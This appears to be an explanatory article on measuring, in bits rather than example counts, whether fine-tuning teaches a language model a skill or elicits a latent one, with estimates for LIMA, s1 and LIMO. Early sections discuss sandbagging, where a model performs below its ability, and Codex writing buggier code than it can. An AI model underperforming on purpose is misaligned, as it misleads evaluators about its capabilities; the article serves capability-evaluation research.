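# Counting bits rather than examples when judging whether fine-tuning taught a skill

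## Why the number of examples is a poor measure

Fine-tuning is extra training that a developer gives a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. A fine-tuning set is much smaller and usually serves one purpose. It might hold exam questions with answers, or programming tasks with working code. The fine-tuned model often succeeds at something that the base model, the version before fine-tuning, failed at. This success alone doesn't show where the skill came from. Elicitation uses training or prompting to bring out a skill that the model already had in latent form. In teaching, training supplies a skill, or an essential part of one, that the model lacked.

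Examples have no standard size, so counting them is a poor way to judge whether fine-tuning taught a skill. One example may be the single word "yes", while another may be a solution of several thousand words that explains the method from the beginning. Evaluators often overlook this difference when they reason that a model must already have had a skill if fifty examples were enough, since nobody could learn organic chemistry from fifty examples. Information theory offers a better unit, the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Evaluators can then ask how many bits the examples carried and whether that was enough to hold the skill.

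### Why an evaluator has to tell the two apart

A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or may have it but not show it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that both cases can produce the same score before training, and that the score can improve with more training data in both.

The right response depends on whether the skill was latent in the model or has to come from outside. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. If the skill was latent, a bound taken from the failed test is wrong, and someone with little data and little computing power may be able to exceed it. If the skill has to come from outside, whoever wants it must first get the information. For a dangerous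 skill, that may be the hard part, because a person who can write out ten correct demonstrations has less need of the model.

A related worry is sandbagging, when a model performs below its ability, whether on purpose or not. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, Carlsmith (2023) considers the idea that if a model can do a task, and people can check the result, then existing training methods will nearly always get the model to do it. Carlsmith's main argument for this is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. The main argument against it is that if no human can demonstrate a task and the model always fails at it, training has no successes to reinforce. Demonstrations solve that problem, but a model that succeeds after seeing them may have learned the skill from them.

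*From Style to Facts* reports a large set of fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models and calls the split between customizing a model for a task and injecting new knowledge "a distinction without a difference". Its evidence is about what makes fine-tuning work well or badly, such as the format of the training text, so an evaluator can still reasonably ask whether fine-tuning taught a skill. The paper is nonetheless a fair warning that the answer won't always be a clear yes or no, because a skill can come partly from the base model and partly from the data.

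### The sample-count criterion

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, gives an early version of the criterion. It defines a model as capable of a task if the model has the capacity for it, "possibly latent", and lists two sufficient conditions. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by improving the prompt, fine-tuning on "a much smaller quantity of data" than pretraining used, editing the model's internals, or using some other technique that draws on latent capabilities without adding new ones. The second is that the model can do another task that requires this one.

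The Codex team needed the definition to show that a model can write worse code than it is able to. They placed three solved problems before each test problem. When the solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote buggier code than when they were correct, and the gap widened with model size. So the model was capable of the better code. The team also claimed that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code, on the assumption that a little fine-tuning would make it respond to an instruction asking for it. They did not run that training. The criterion was still a working assumption, and the team acknowledged in a footnote that the definition has problems they had no room to discuss.

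Almost any fine-tuning set is small compared with pretraining, including the 14.3 million instructions in one experiment that Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* cites as evidence for teaching. Requiring that a technique harness latent capabilities also partly assumes what an evaluator wants to find out.

Readers of Carlsmith's post ran into the same trouble. One objected that if "capable" means "quick fine-tuning brings it out", then the hypothesis about sandbagging is true by definition. Another proposed that a model is capable of a task if it would start doing it after fine-tuning on at most 1,000 demonstrations. The people writing the demonstrations should know the task, but should not optimize the set hard for its effect on this particular model. That restriction is needed because the effect of 1,000 examples can vary greatly depending on what their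 writers put into them, and capping the number of examples doesn't limit this.

### Ten labels and ten worked solutions

Suppose a fine-tuning set has ten chemistry questions, each labeled "yes" or "no". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them. If the questions, the base model and the training procedure (including its random choices) are fixed, training can produce at most 1,024 different models, one for each set of labels. The labels only determine which of these models training produces, so they carry at most 10 bits. If the model then goes from guessing to passing a long chemistry exam, the labels cannot have supplied the chemistry it needed, because that much chemistry doesn't fit in 10 bits.

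The second set has ten examples, each a problem with a worked solution of 3,000 words. If we assume for simplicity that the base model gives each next word a probability of one half, each word carries one bit and the ten solutions carry 30,000 bits. That is enough for a general method, a page of formulas and many facts. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels could carry at most a third as much.

Both sets have ten examples, so a criterion based on sample count treats them alike. Yet success after training on the first is strong evidence of elicitation, while success after training on the second, taken alone, is weak evidence of anything. The rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes an attempt and receives a score, resemble the first set. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) estimates that a pass-or-fail reward provides about one bit, even when the attempt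 runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The 10-bit limit covers only the labels. A person who writes the questions with the answers in mind can put information in the questions too.

### Five measures of information

The rest of the argument relies on a few standard quantities, all based on the idea that the less expected an outcome is, the more information it carries.

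**Surprisal** is the information in a single outcome. If a model gave the outcome y probability p(y), its surprisal is

−log₂ p(y) bits.

An outcome with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain one carries none.

**Entropy** is the average surprisal of a source whose true probabilities P one knows:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

A label that is "yes" nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label that is "yes" half the time.

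**Cross-entropy** is the average surprisal when outcomes follow P but the model predicts with some other probabilities Q:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y).

For the nine-in-ten label, a model that always predicts fifty-fifty has a cross-entropy of 1 bit per label, which is 0.53 bits above the minimum possible because its predictions don't match the label's actual frequencies. Language-model training reduces this same cross-entropy, so training logs already contain it, usually in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so a loss of 0.69 nats is 1 bit.

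**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, for someone who knows X. Suppose that one of two rules is in force, each with probability one half. Under the first a label is "yes" nine times in ten, and under the second one time in ten. A single label then gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about which rule it is. A label that comes from a coin toss has a full bit of entropy and no mutual information with any rule, which is why a large data set need not be an instructive one.

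**Description length** is the number of bits needed to write data down in a stated code. If the code comes from a model's probabilities, the description length of a data set D is the sum of its surprisals:

L(D) = −log₂ Q(D).

Encoding ten binary labels takes 10 bits if the code treats both answers as equally likely, but only about 1.5 bits if it uses a model that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. A real code can come within a bit or two of this total for the whole message, so it is fine to count fractions of a bit.

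### The same data for different receivers

Ten bits in one code and 1.5 in another, for the same ten labels: description length depends on what the receiver already has. Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a model. Bob has the questions. Alice has the questions and the answers, and she sends Bob the answers in a code based on the model's own predictions. An answer that the model expects costs almost nothing to send, while a surprising one costs a great deal. (In the full scheme both of them also retrain their copies as the answers arrive.)

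If Bob had no model, Alice would have to send that as well. The statistician Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length, from 1978, counts both parts:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M),

the bits that describe the model M plus the bits that describe the data with its help. Imagine a thousand labels that mark whether a number is even. Someone who knows the rule needs no bits at all. Someone who does not know it needs one short sentence and then no more. With neither the rule nor any way to express it, the receiver needs all thousand labels, at a bit each.

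The number of bits in fine-tuning data has to be calculated for the particular base model, which already knows a great deal before fine-tuning starts. The ten worked solutions were 30,000 bits long for a base model that gave each word a probability of one half. For a stronger base model that gave each word a probability of 0.95, the same text would be only about 2,200 bits long. An evaluator who used the first figure for the second model would overstate the information by a factor of more than thirteen.

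### The argument in steps

The data-processing inequality states that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the digits easier to read, but it cannot restore digits that the blur wiped out. In symbols, if X affects Z only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Training is processing of this kind. A skill (X) shapes the demonstrations (Y), which shape the fine-tuned model (Z), and the training procedure has no other access to the skill.

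The move from counting examples to counting information is recent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recast elicitation as fine-tuning under a limit on information. Donoway and colleagues then supplied the main premise of the argument here, that a model can gain at most as much generalizable information as its training data contain.

1. Whatever the fine-tuned model contains about the skill came from the base model or from the fine-tuning data.
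2. Training cannot add to what those two contain between them. This is the data-processing inequality.
3. On average, the data cannot contribute more bits than their description length for a receiver that holds the base model. Call this B.
4. Doing the task as well as the fine-tuned model does it takes at least K bits about the task.
5. So if B is smaller than K, at least K − B of those bits were in the base model beforehand.

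Steps 1 to 3 fit on one line. With S for the skill, M₀ for the base model, M₁ for the fine-tuned one and D for the data,

I(S; M₁) ≤ I(S; M₀) + I(S; D | M₀),

and the last term is at most B. The weak step is the fourth, because nobody hands the evaluator a value for K, and a skill that the model could work out by computation from what it already contains may need no new bits at all.

A small B also shows that the data cannot have taught the skill, whereas a large B shows only that they could have, since most of those 30,000 bits may concern wording. B is an upper limit on the information the data supply, and it predicts poorly how much the model learns from them. *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 learned to give the best next move in a chess game. The results depended on whether the game so far appeared in standard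 chess notation or as a conversation in which the two sides exchanged moves, although the information was about the same. *From Style to Facts* likewise found that new knowledge generalized much better from questions and answers than from documents.

A single yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit, although the average over both answers cannot exceed one bit. Donoway and colleagues call it a confusion to think that such a label can never provide more. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely, and the learner sees an example that only one of them fits. That one label reduces uncertainty about the rule from 10 bits to zero. If one rule predicts "yes" and the other 1,023 predict "no", a "yes" has probability 1/1,024, so its surprisal is exactly 10 bits. But a "yes" is so rare that the label provides only about 0.01 bits on average. Their formal proposition does not break the one-bit limit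 either, because its two conditions together force the number of rules to equal the number of possible labels. The case does show that an evaluator should count each label's surprisal under the base model, rather than a flat one bit per label.

The same reasoning explains how one example can be enough when the skill is latent. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can produce all three needs to learn only which kind of reply the user wants. If the three are equally likely, that takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and none of that information is about arithmetic. *Bits That Count* reports experiments on several model families, with tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, in which eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance.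 In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough. Its controlled experiments tie the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

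## Setting an upper limit on the information in a set of demonstrations

To judge whether fine-tuning taught a skill, an evaluator should first find an upper limit on the information the demonstrations could have given the base model. Any lossless compression method provides one. If a method can shrink a data set to n bits and restore it exactly, the data set holds at most about n bits of information about anything, including the skill. Different methods give different limits, and the evaluator can use the smallest.

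### File size, compressed size and surprisal

The limits can be far apart. In *s1*, for example, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions, most in mathematics and the sciences. Each question came with a reasoning trace (a written-out train of thought) and a solution. The set has 4.7 million tokens in total.

The crudest limit is the size of the file. Plain text takes about 8 bits per character. At three characters per token, a rough guess for mathematical text, the s1 data fill 14 megabytes, or 113 million bits. Measuring the file size doesn't require the base model, but it counts the full 8 bits for every letter, even in predictable words such as "therefore".

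Ordinary compression programs such as gzip give a lower limit because they assign shorter codes to common patterns. If gzip shrinks the s1 file to a third of its size, which is typical for text, the limit falls to 38 million bits. But gzip mostly exploits repeated strings and can't use grammar or arithmetic, so it uses bits to encode the answer to 7 × 8 as if it could have been any number.

The tightest of the three limits comes from encoding the data with the base model's predictions. The standard method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Each token multiplies the interval's width by the probability the model gave that token. After three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the interval is 1/64 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 6 bits, the sum of the three surprisals (1 + 2 + 3). At 1.2 bits per token, a figure explained below, the s1 data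 come to 5.6 million bits, a twentieth of the file size.

Surprisal usually gives the smallest limit because large language models compress text far better than gzip does, as *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) notes. Gzip can give a smaller one, for example when the data has long verbatim repeats or an invented notation that the base model predicts badly. Running gzip takes seconds, so it is worth checking.

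### Computing the total surprisal

For examples with prompts xᵢ and responses made of tokens yᵢ,₁, yᵢ,₂ and so on, the total is

B = −Σᵢ Σₜ log₂ p₀(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

where p₀ is the probability under the base model. The evaluator feeds each prompt and its demonstration to the base model together, in the same template that the fine-tuning used, and reads off the log-probability of every response token. The model doesn't have to generate anything. Adding up the log-probabilities and changing the sign gives the total in nats, or in bits after division by ln 2 (about 0.693). Nobody has to run the arithmetic coder, because the loss already gives the compressed size, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out.

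The calculation takes little compute. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) scored 5,000 long reasoning traces with a 7-billion-parameter model in under an hour on a single GPU. For traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the average surprisal under the base model Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.83 nats per token. That is 0.83 / 0.693 = 1.2 bits per token, so a 5,000-token trace comes to about 6,000 bits.

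A few mistakes are easy to make. Training software usually logs the average loss per token, which the evaluator must multiply by the number of response tokens, not by the number of examples. The probabilities should be the model's raw ones, because sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens would give some of the demonstration's tokens a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. And the evaluator should score each example once, with the untouched base model. The s1 team went through their data five times, but the later passes brought no new data. (The losses from the first pass of training add up to something else, the cost under prequential coding, in which the model learns as it goes.)

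When a company doesn't release log-probabilities for its model, the evaluator can use an open model as a stand-in, provided the stand-in is no better at the task than the base model. A stronger stand-in would make the total too low, because it would assign higher probability to the solutions than the base model would.

### The totals for LIMA, s1 and LIMO

Three data sets did much to popularize the idea that a few examples only bring out what pretraining has already put into a model. The oldest is the set of 1,000 prompts and responses that Zhou, Liu and colleagues used in *LIMA* (2023) to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA 65B. They proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Their evidence was that human raters judged the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases,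 and at least as good as those of Google's Bard in 58%. The comparison has no score for the base model, so it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning added.

In the s1 results, the base model scored 26.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 problems for strong high-school students, and the fine-tuned model scored 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when Muennighoff and colleagues made the model think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. They suggest that the ability to reason was already present and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

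Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same base model on 800 examples. Its score rose from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. An earlier version of the data had 817 examples; the revised version was released on July 30, 2025, according to the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). The two teams report different AIME scores for the same base model, at least partly because the LIMO team averaged four random attempts per problem, while the s1 team by default took one attempt without randomness. AIME has only 30 problems, so choices like this can move a score by several points.

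None of the three papers gives a total surprisal, so the bit counts in the table are rough estimates from assumed values, not measurements. The LIMA estimate uses 2.5 bits per token, which is plausible for human-written web text under a model of that generation. The s1 and LIMO estimates use 1.2 bits per token, which Yang and colleagues measured with a smaller relative of the base model. LIMO's token count is also assumed. Ye and colleagues say only that every response is shorter than 16,384 tokens, so the table uses 8,912 tokens per response, the average across the eleven teacher models that Yang and colleagues studied.

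| Data set | Base model | Examples | Tokens | Assumed bits per token | Estimated upper limit | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | LLaMA 65B | 1,000 | 685,000 in responses (about 750,000 in all) | 2.5 | 1.7 million bits | not tested |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 4.7 million | 1.2 | 5.6 million bits | 26.7% to 50.0% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 800 | 7.1 million (assumed) | 1.2 | 8.6 million bits | 16.5% to 63.3% |

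LIMO has the fewest examples, 800, but the largest total, 8.6 million bits. LIMA and s1 have the same number of examples, but s1's total is more than three times as large. The assumed surprisal could easily be off by a factor of almost two, since the averages that Yang and colleagues list for six teachers range from about 0.8 to 2.0 bits per token. That would put s1 between 3.8 and 9.4 million bits. Even so, all three totals would stay in the millions or close to it. LIMO's total would fill about a megabyte, roughly the plain text of two novels, so "only 800 examples" is a poor description of how much the model had to learn from.

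### How much of the total concerns the task

Most of those bits may have nothing to do with mathematics. If X stands for the prompts, Y for the responses, S for the skill and M₀ for the base model, the average total surprisal splits into three parts:

E[B] = I(S; Y | X, M₀) + H(Y | X, S, M₀) + mismatch.

The first term is the information that the responses give about the skill, beyond what the base model and the prompts already contain. The second is the variation that would remain even if one knew the skill completely, because a competent writer can phrase the same solution in many ways, choose between two valid methods, or make a slip. The third, the mismatch, is the number of extra bits needed because the base model's predictions don't fit the data, for example when the demonstrations use a layout that the model doesn't expect. None of the terms can be negative, so B is a valid upper limit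 on the first, though a loose one when the other two are large.

A trace by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B contains the words "Check no extra trick". Yang and colleagues list the surprisal of each word under Qwen-2.5-7B, and the four values add up to 32.5 nats, or 47 bits. Those bits come from the clipped style, and the words would hardly help anyone solve the problem. A number that settles the problem may add almost no bits if the previous lines make it predictable.

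Format can account for most of the total in the same way. *Learning to Reason* (2025) describes fine-tuning Nemotron-Nano-12B-V2 separately on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and from gpt-oss. The loss on the DeepSeek-R1 traces started very low and barely changed, probably because an earlier stage of training had already included such traces. The loss on the gpt-oss traces started much higher and fell gradually. The two fine-tuned models reached similar accuracy, so the extra surprisal of the gpt-oss traces added little or no skill.

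The extreme case is text that the base model wrote itself. Suppose it produces 1,000 solutions of 4,700 tokens each, with an average surprisal of 0.5 bits per token, and a developer fine-tunes it on all of them without checking any. The total surprisal is 2.35 million bits, but the first term is zero because the solutions depend only on the base model, the prompts and the random numbers used in sampling. The 2.35 million bits only record which of its many possible answers the model happened to give. If someone who can recognize good solutions picks the best of 32 attempts at each problem, the choice adds at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits per problem, or 5,000 bits for the whole set, which is about a five-hundredth of its total surprisal.

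*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a general way to separate structure from chance. It defines epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data under a limit on computation, and counts the random remainder as entropy. Measuring epiplexity would remove the coin tosses from the total, but it would not isolate the skill, because a consistent writing style is also structure that a model can learn. To separate the two, an evaluator needs a comparison, such as a second data set with the same style and layout but without the skill.

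### What large and small totals allow

A limit of several million bits is too high to settle whether LIMO taught its model something essential about competition mathematics. The best evidence comes from a different experiment, in which Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 examples. It has the same architecture as their main base model, but its pretraining data had weaker mathematics and code. It reached 9.2% on AIME, against 63.3% for the newer model. Because the demonstrations were identical, the large difference must come from the models' earlier training. This is good evidence that much of the newer model's skill was latent. The demonstrations could still have taught it something, since the older model may have lacked the background to learn from them, much as a student without algebra gains little from a calculus lecture.

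A small total is far more informative. AIME answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999, so an answer without any working carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits on average, or just under 10. A thousand such answers carry at most 10,000 bits, less than a five-hundredth of the estimate for s1. Calculating this limit doesn't require the base model's log-probabilities, because a code that treats all 1,000 answers as equally likely is enough. If training on these answers alone had produced the same gain as the full traces, the answers could have supplied at most about 1,250 bytes, or less than a page of text. Any other information the skill required would have had to come from the base model or, as noted earlier, from the wording of the questions. The amount of information the skill requires has to be estimated separately.

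### Prompts, duplicates and stronger authors

The formula for B counts only the responses, on the assumption that the prompts themselves give nothing away. Donoway and colleagues do the same when they let Bob have the questions in advance. But by the chain rule for mutual information,

I(S; X, Y | M₀) = I(S; X | M₀) + I(S; Y | X, M₀),

and the first term on the right is the information in the prompts. Muennighoff and colleagues did not train their model to predict the questions, as is common. That doesn't make the term zero, because the questions still affect every update that the model makes while learning the responses. A question that states a useful theorem can therefore teach it.

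Leaving the prompts out is reasonable when they come from a standard source unrelated to the person supplying the skill. Otherwise the evaluator should add the prompts' surprisal, which is often a small correction. LIMA's prompts have about 75,000 tokens, and at 2.5 bits each they raise its total by 11%. Choosing prompts from an existing pool adds even fewer bits. s1 selected 1,000 questions from 59,029, and for a receiver who already has the pool, about 7,300 bits are enough to specify any such selection, or a little over 7 bits per question. The selection was not neutral, since s1 mostly dropped questions that the base model could already solve, but it could not have conveyed more than those 7,300 bits.

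Duplicates inflate the total. If a data set contains the same 300-bit answer to the same question 1,000 times, the formula gives 300,000 bits, although "repeat this 1,000 times" would add only a few bits to the original 300. The evaluator should remove exact copies before scoring. Near-copies are harder to handle because each has a few new words, and scoring with the frozen base model counts all the repeated words again. It also recounts any layout that every example shares. Prequential coding largely fixes this, since the model has already learned the repeated part by the time it scores the later examples.

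Text that the training run cuts off shouldn't count either. In one test, Muennighoff and colleagues limited training sequences to 4,096 tokens, which cut 74% of the examples short. That model scored 30.0% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the model trained on full traces. A total computed from the original files would have been too high for the model trained on the shortened examples.

The amount of task information in demonstrations also depends on who wrote them. The base model's own unfiltered text adds nothing new about the task, while a stronger model or a human expert can include steps that the base model would never have found. Their demonstrations can in principle contain any amount of task information up to the full limit. The s1 traces came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. A week after publishing them, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same 1,000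 questions and repeated the training. The score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, both without the "Wait" technique. Since the questions were the same, the gain must have come from the traces, allowing for some noise in a 30-problem test. The new traces may have contained better mathematics, since an AI grader judged 63.0% of them correct, up from 53.6%, or their style may have suited the base model better.

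A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. Yang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen-2.5-3B on traces from eleven teachers. It averaged 29.6% on four mathematics benchmarks when trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 34.2% when trained on traces from Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion. Surprisal didn't reliably predict the results either. For the larger student Qwen-2.5-7B, the traces with the highest surprisal, from GPT-OSS-20B, gave one of the weakest results. The traces with the lowest surprisal among the six teachers listed, from Magistral-Small, did only moderately well.

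## Measuring how many bits the model absorbs as it trains

When 1,000 demonstrations all follow one unfamiliar rule, scoring with the frozen base model counts the rule 1,000 times, although a learner might have picked it up from the first twenty. Prequential coding removes this repetition by letting the model learn while the encoding goes on:

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into blocks.
2. Have the current model (at the start, the base model) predict the responses in the next block, and record their total surprisal.
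3. Train the model on that block.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no blocks remain, then add up the recorded surprisals.

With blocks of one example, the total is

L_preq = −Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. This is the length of a real code, because the receiver can keep up. Bob decodes a block with his copy of the model, trains the copy exactly as Alice trained hers, and is then ready for the next block. They only have to agree beforehand on the training settings and on a seed for the random numbers. Alice never sends the trained weights, yet Bob has them at the end. Like the frozen-model total, L_preq is an upper limit on the information in the responses, so the evaluator can use whichever is smaller.

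Suppose a base model can only guess at a set of 1,000 two-choice labels. Each label then takes 1 bit to encode, so the frozen model would need 1,000 bits for the whole set. Once a model has learned the rule, each label takes 0.1 bit. A model that learns the rule after 20 labels encodes the set in 20 × 1 + 980 × 0.1 = 118 bits, while one that learns it after 600 needs 600 × 1 + 400 × 0.1 = 640 bits. Both end up equally good, so their final scores would be the same even though one needed thirty times as many labels as the other.

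### Where the method comes from

"Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". The statistician A. P. Dawid introduced the approach in 1984, and Voita and Titov, discussed below, credit the code to a paper Rissanen published that year. The code later proved useful for neural networks, which seemed to do badly by the standard of minimum description length because their weights take so many bits to send. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, usually far more than the labels the network predicts.

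Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several ways around this problem. The labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits take 60,000 × log₂ 10 = 199,000 bits to encode without any learning. The usual remedy was a variational method, which treats each weight as a range of plausible values and so avoids using bits on needless precision. Its best code for the MNIST labels took more than 22,000 bits, including those for the weights, while the prequential code took 4,100. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, the labels took 166,000 bits without learning, 89,000 with the variational method and 45,300 with prequential coding. The result surprised them because variational training explicitly minimizes its own code length, while the prequential code relied on ordinary training.

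Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the same code to probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. High accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. As a control, Voita and Titov gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. At the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones only 173,000. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probe designs tested, but the random tags never had the shorter code.

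Voita and Titov's variational codes were about as short as their prequential ones. They suggest that the large gap Blier and Ollivier found between the two kinds of code may come from the variational method that Blier and Ollivier chose. For fine-tuning, the prequential code has the practical advantage that it needs no special training method.

### Excess description length

Most of the 118 bits in the quick learner's total are not about the rule. Even after learning it, the model needs 0.1 bit per label, or 100 bits for 1,000 labels, perhaps because some labels are wrong or ambiguous. Donoway and colleagues subtract this remainder. They define the excess description length, or EDL, as

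EDL = L_preq − n · L_test(θ*),

where n is the number of training examples, θ* is the final model and L_test(θ*) is its average surprisal on held-out examples from the same source. If the held-out labels also cost 0.1 bit each, the quick learner's EDL is 118 − 100 = 18 bits and the slow learner's is 640 − 100 = 540 bits.

L_preq is the area under the curve when surprisal is plotted against the number of examples seen. EDL is the part of that area above a horizontal line at the final held-out loss. For the quick learner, this part is a rectangle 20 labels wide and 0.9 bits high. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets the area above the loss where the curve levels off as the description length of the final model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* treats the area above the final loss as a simple heuristic and prefers an estimate that adds up how far a student model's predictions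 are from a teacher's during training.

The held-out set keeps memorization from inflating EDL. Suppose the quick learner goes through its data five times and ends with a surprisal of 0.01 bits per training label, while its surprisal on held-out labels stays at 0.1 bits. Its EDL is still 18 bits, because L_preq counts only the first encounter with each label and the subtracted term uses new labels. Blier and Ollivier instead subtract the final model's loss on the training data, which would give 118 − 10 = 108 bits, 90 of them from memorizing individual labels. If the extra passes raise the held-out surprisal to 0.15 bits, EDL becomes 118 − 150 = −32 bits. A clearly negative value is a sign of overtraining.

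Whitney and colleagues introduced an older measure, surplus description length, in 2021. It subtracts n · L*, where L* is the lowest loss that any model of the given type could reach. If L* were 0.05 bits in the example, the quick learner's surplus would be 118 − 50 = 68 bits. Evaluators rarely know L*, but they can always measure a held-out loss. Since the final model can't beat the best possible one, EDL is never larger than the surplus, apart from sampling error.

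### What the theorems establish

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data. This condition generally holds with small learning rates and early stopping, but it can fail with large learning rates or when training continues long after the held-out loss has stopped falling.

A further result links EDL to the improvement in predictions:

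average final loss = average loss during the first pass − EDL / n.

For the quick learner this is 0.118 − 0.018 = 0.1, and for the slow one 0.640 − 0.540 = 0.1. Donoway and colleagues present the result as a bound on how much training improves generalization, but EDL/n measures only the improvement over the average model during training. The quick learner's predictions improved by 0.9 bits per label, fifty times its EDL per label. A small EDL can therefore accompany a large gain in performance, and elicitation should produce both.

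The paper also shows that EDL per example and the surplus per example agree in the limit of unlimited data, if training comes ever closer to the best possible model. The difference between the two totals, n · (L_test − L*), can still keep growing, for instance in proportion to √n.

For some time it was an open question whether the excess describes the trained model. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the prequential code must contain the model, since Bob ends up with it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this. It shows that prequential regret, the amount by which the running total exceeds the code length of the data under a fixed model, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. The code for those parameters is based on how likely the training algorithm is to produce them from the given inputs. This supports reading the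 area as information in the model, although EDL is a different quantity because it subtracts a held-out loss.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

The split of the base model's total surprisal into skill, leftover variation and mismatch has a counterpart here. Let S stand for everything in the data that would help with new examples, including the format as well as the skill. Then the average prequential total is

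E[L_preq] = I(S; Y | X, M₀) + n · h + inefficiency,

where h is the surprisal per example that would remain for someone who knew S perfectly. The inefficiency is the number of extra bits that the learner needs compared with an ideal one. Subtracting n · L_test gives

E[EDL] = I(S; Y | X, M₀) + inefficiency − n · (E[L_test] − h).

EDL is too large when the model learns slowly and too small when it stops learning before it has learned everything, because the subtraction then removes the loss from what it hasn't learned along with the noise.

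The second error can be serious, as one of Donoway and colleagues' own toy models illustrates. It is based on the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many packets one must buy to complete a set of randomly distributed coupons. A task consists of K separate concepts, each example covers one of them at random, and seeing a concept once is enough to learn it. If learning a concept saves Δ bits on every later example of it, then

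EDL ≈ K Δ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

The table applies this formula to 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts, with Δ = 1 bit and no noise. Each new fact takes exactly 1 bit to send and each familiar one takes none, so the prequential total equals the number of facts the model has learned.

| Examples | Facts learned, and prequential total in bits | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
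| 100 | 63.2 | 26.4 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83.3 | 53.4 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.10 |

After 100 examples the model has learned 63 bits' worth of facts, but its EDL is only 26 bits. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as a tighter upper bound than the prequential total on the predictive information a model can extract from its data. That is true for their notion of information, which measures average improvement on new examples, but not for the number of facts learned. An evaluator who wants to argue that the data were too small to contain a skill should rely on L_preq, minus a cautious estimate of the noise if one is available. EDL is a reasonable substitute only when the final model has little left to learn.

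### What elicitation and teaching should look like

To see how EDL depends on the amount of data, an evaluator fine-tunes the base model separately on, say, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, because each data set size requires its own final model. Donoway and colleagues predict two patterns. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start as the data set grows, and total EDL is small compared with the improvement. In teaching, EDL per example rises at first, and total EDL is large compared with the improvement. They also expect the two cases to differ in how many bits each trained parameter must store.

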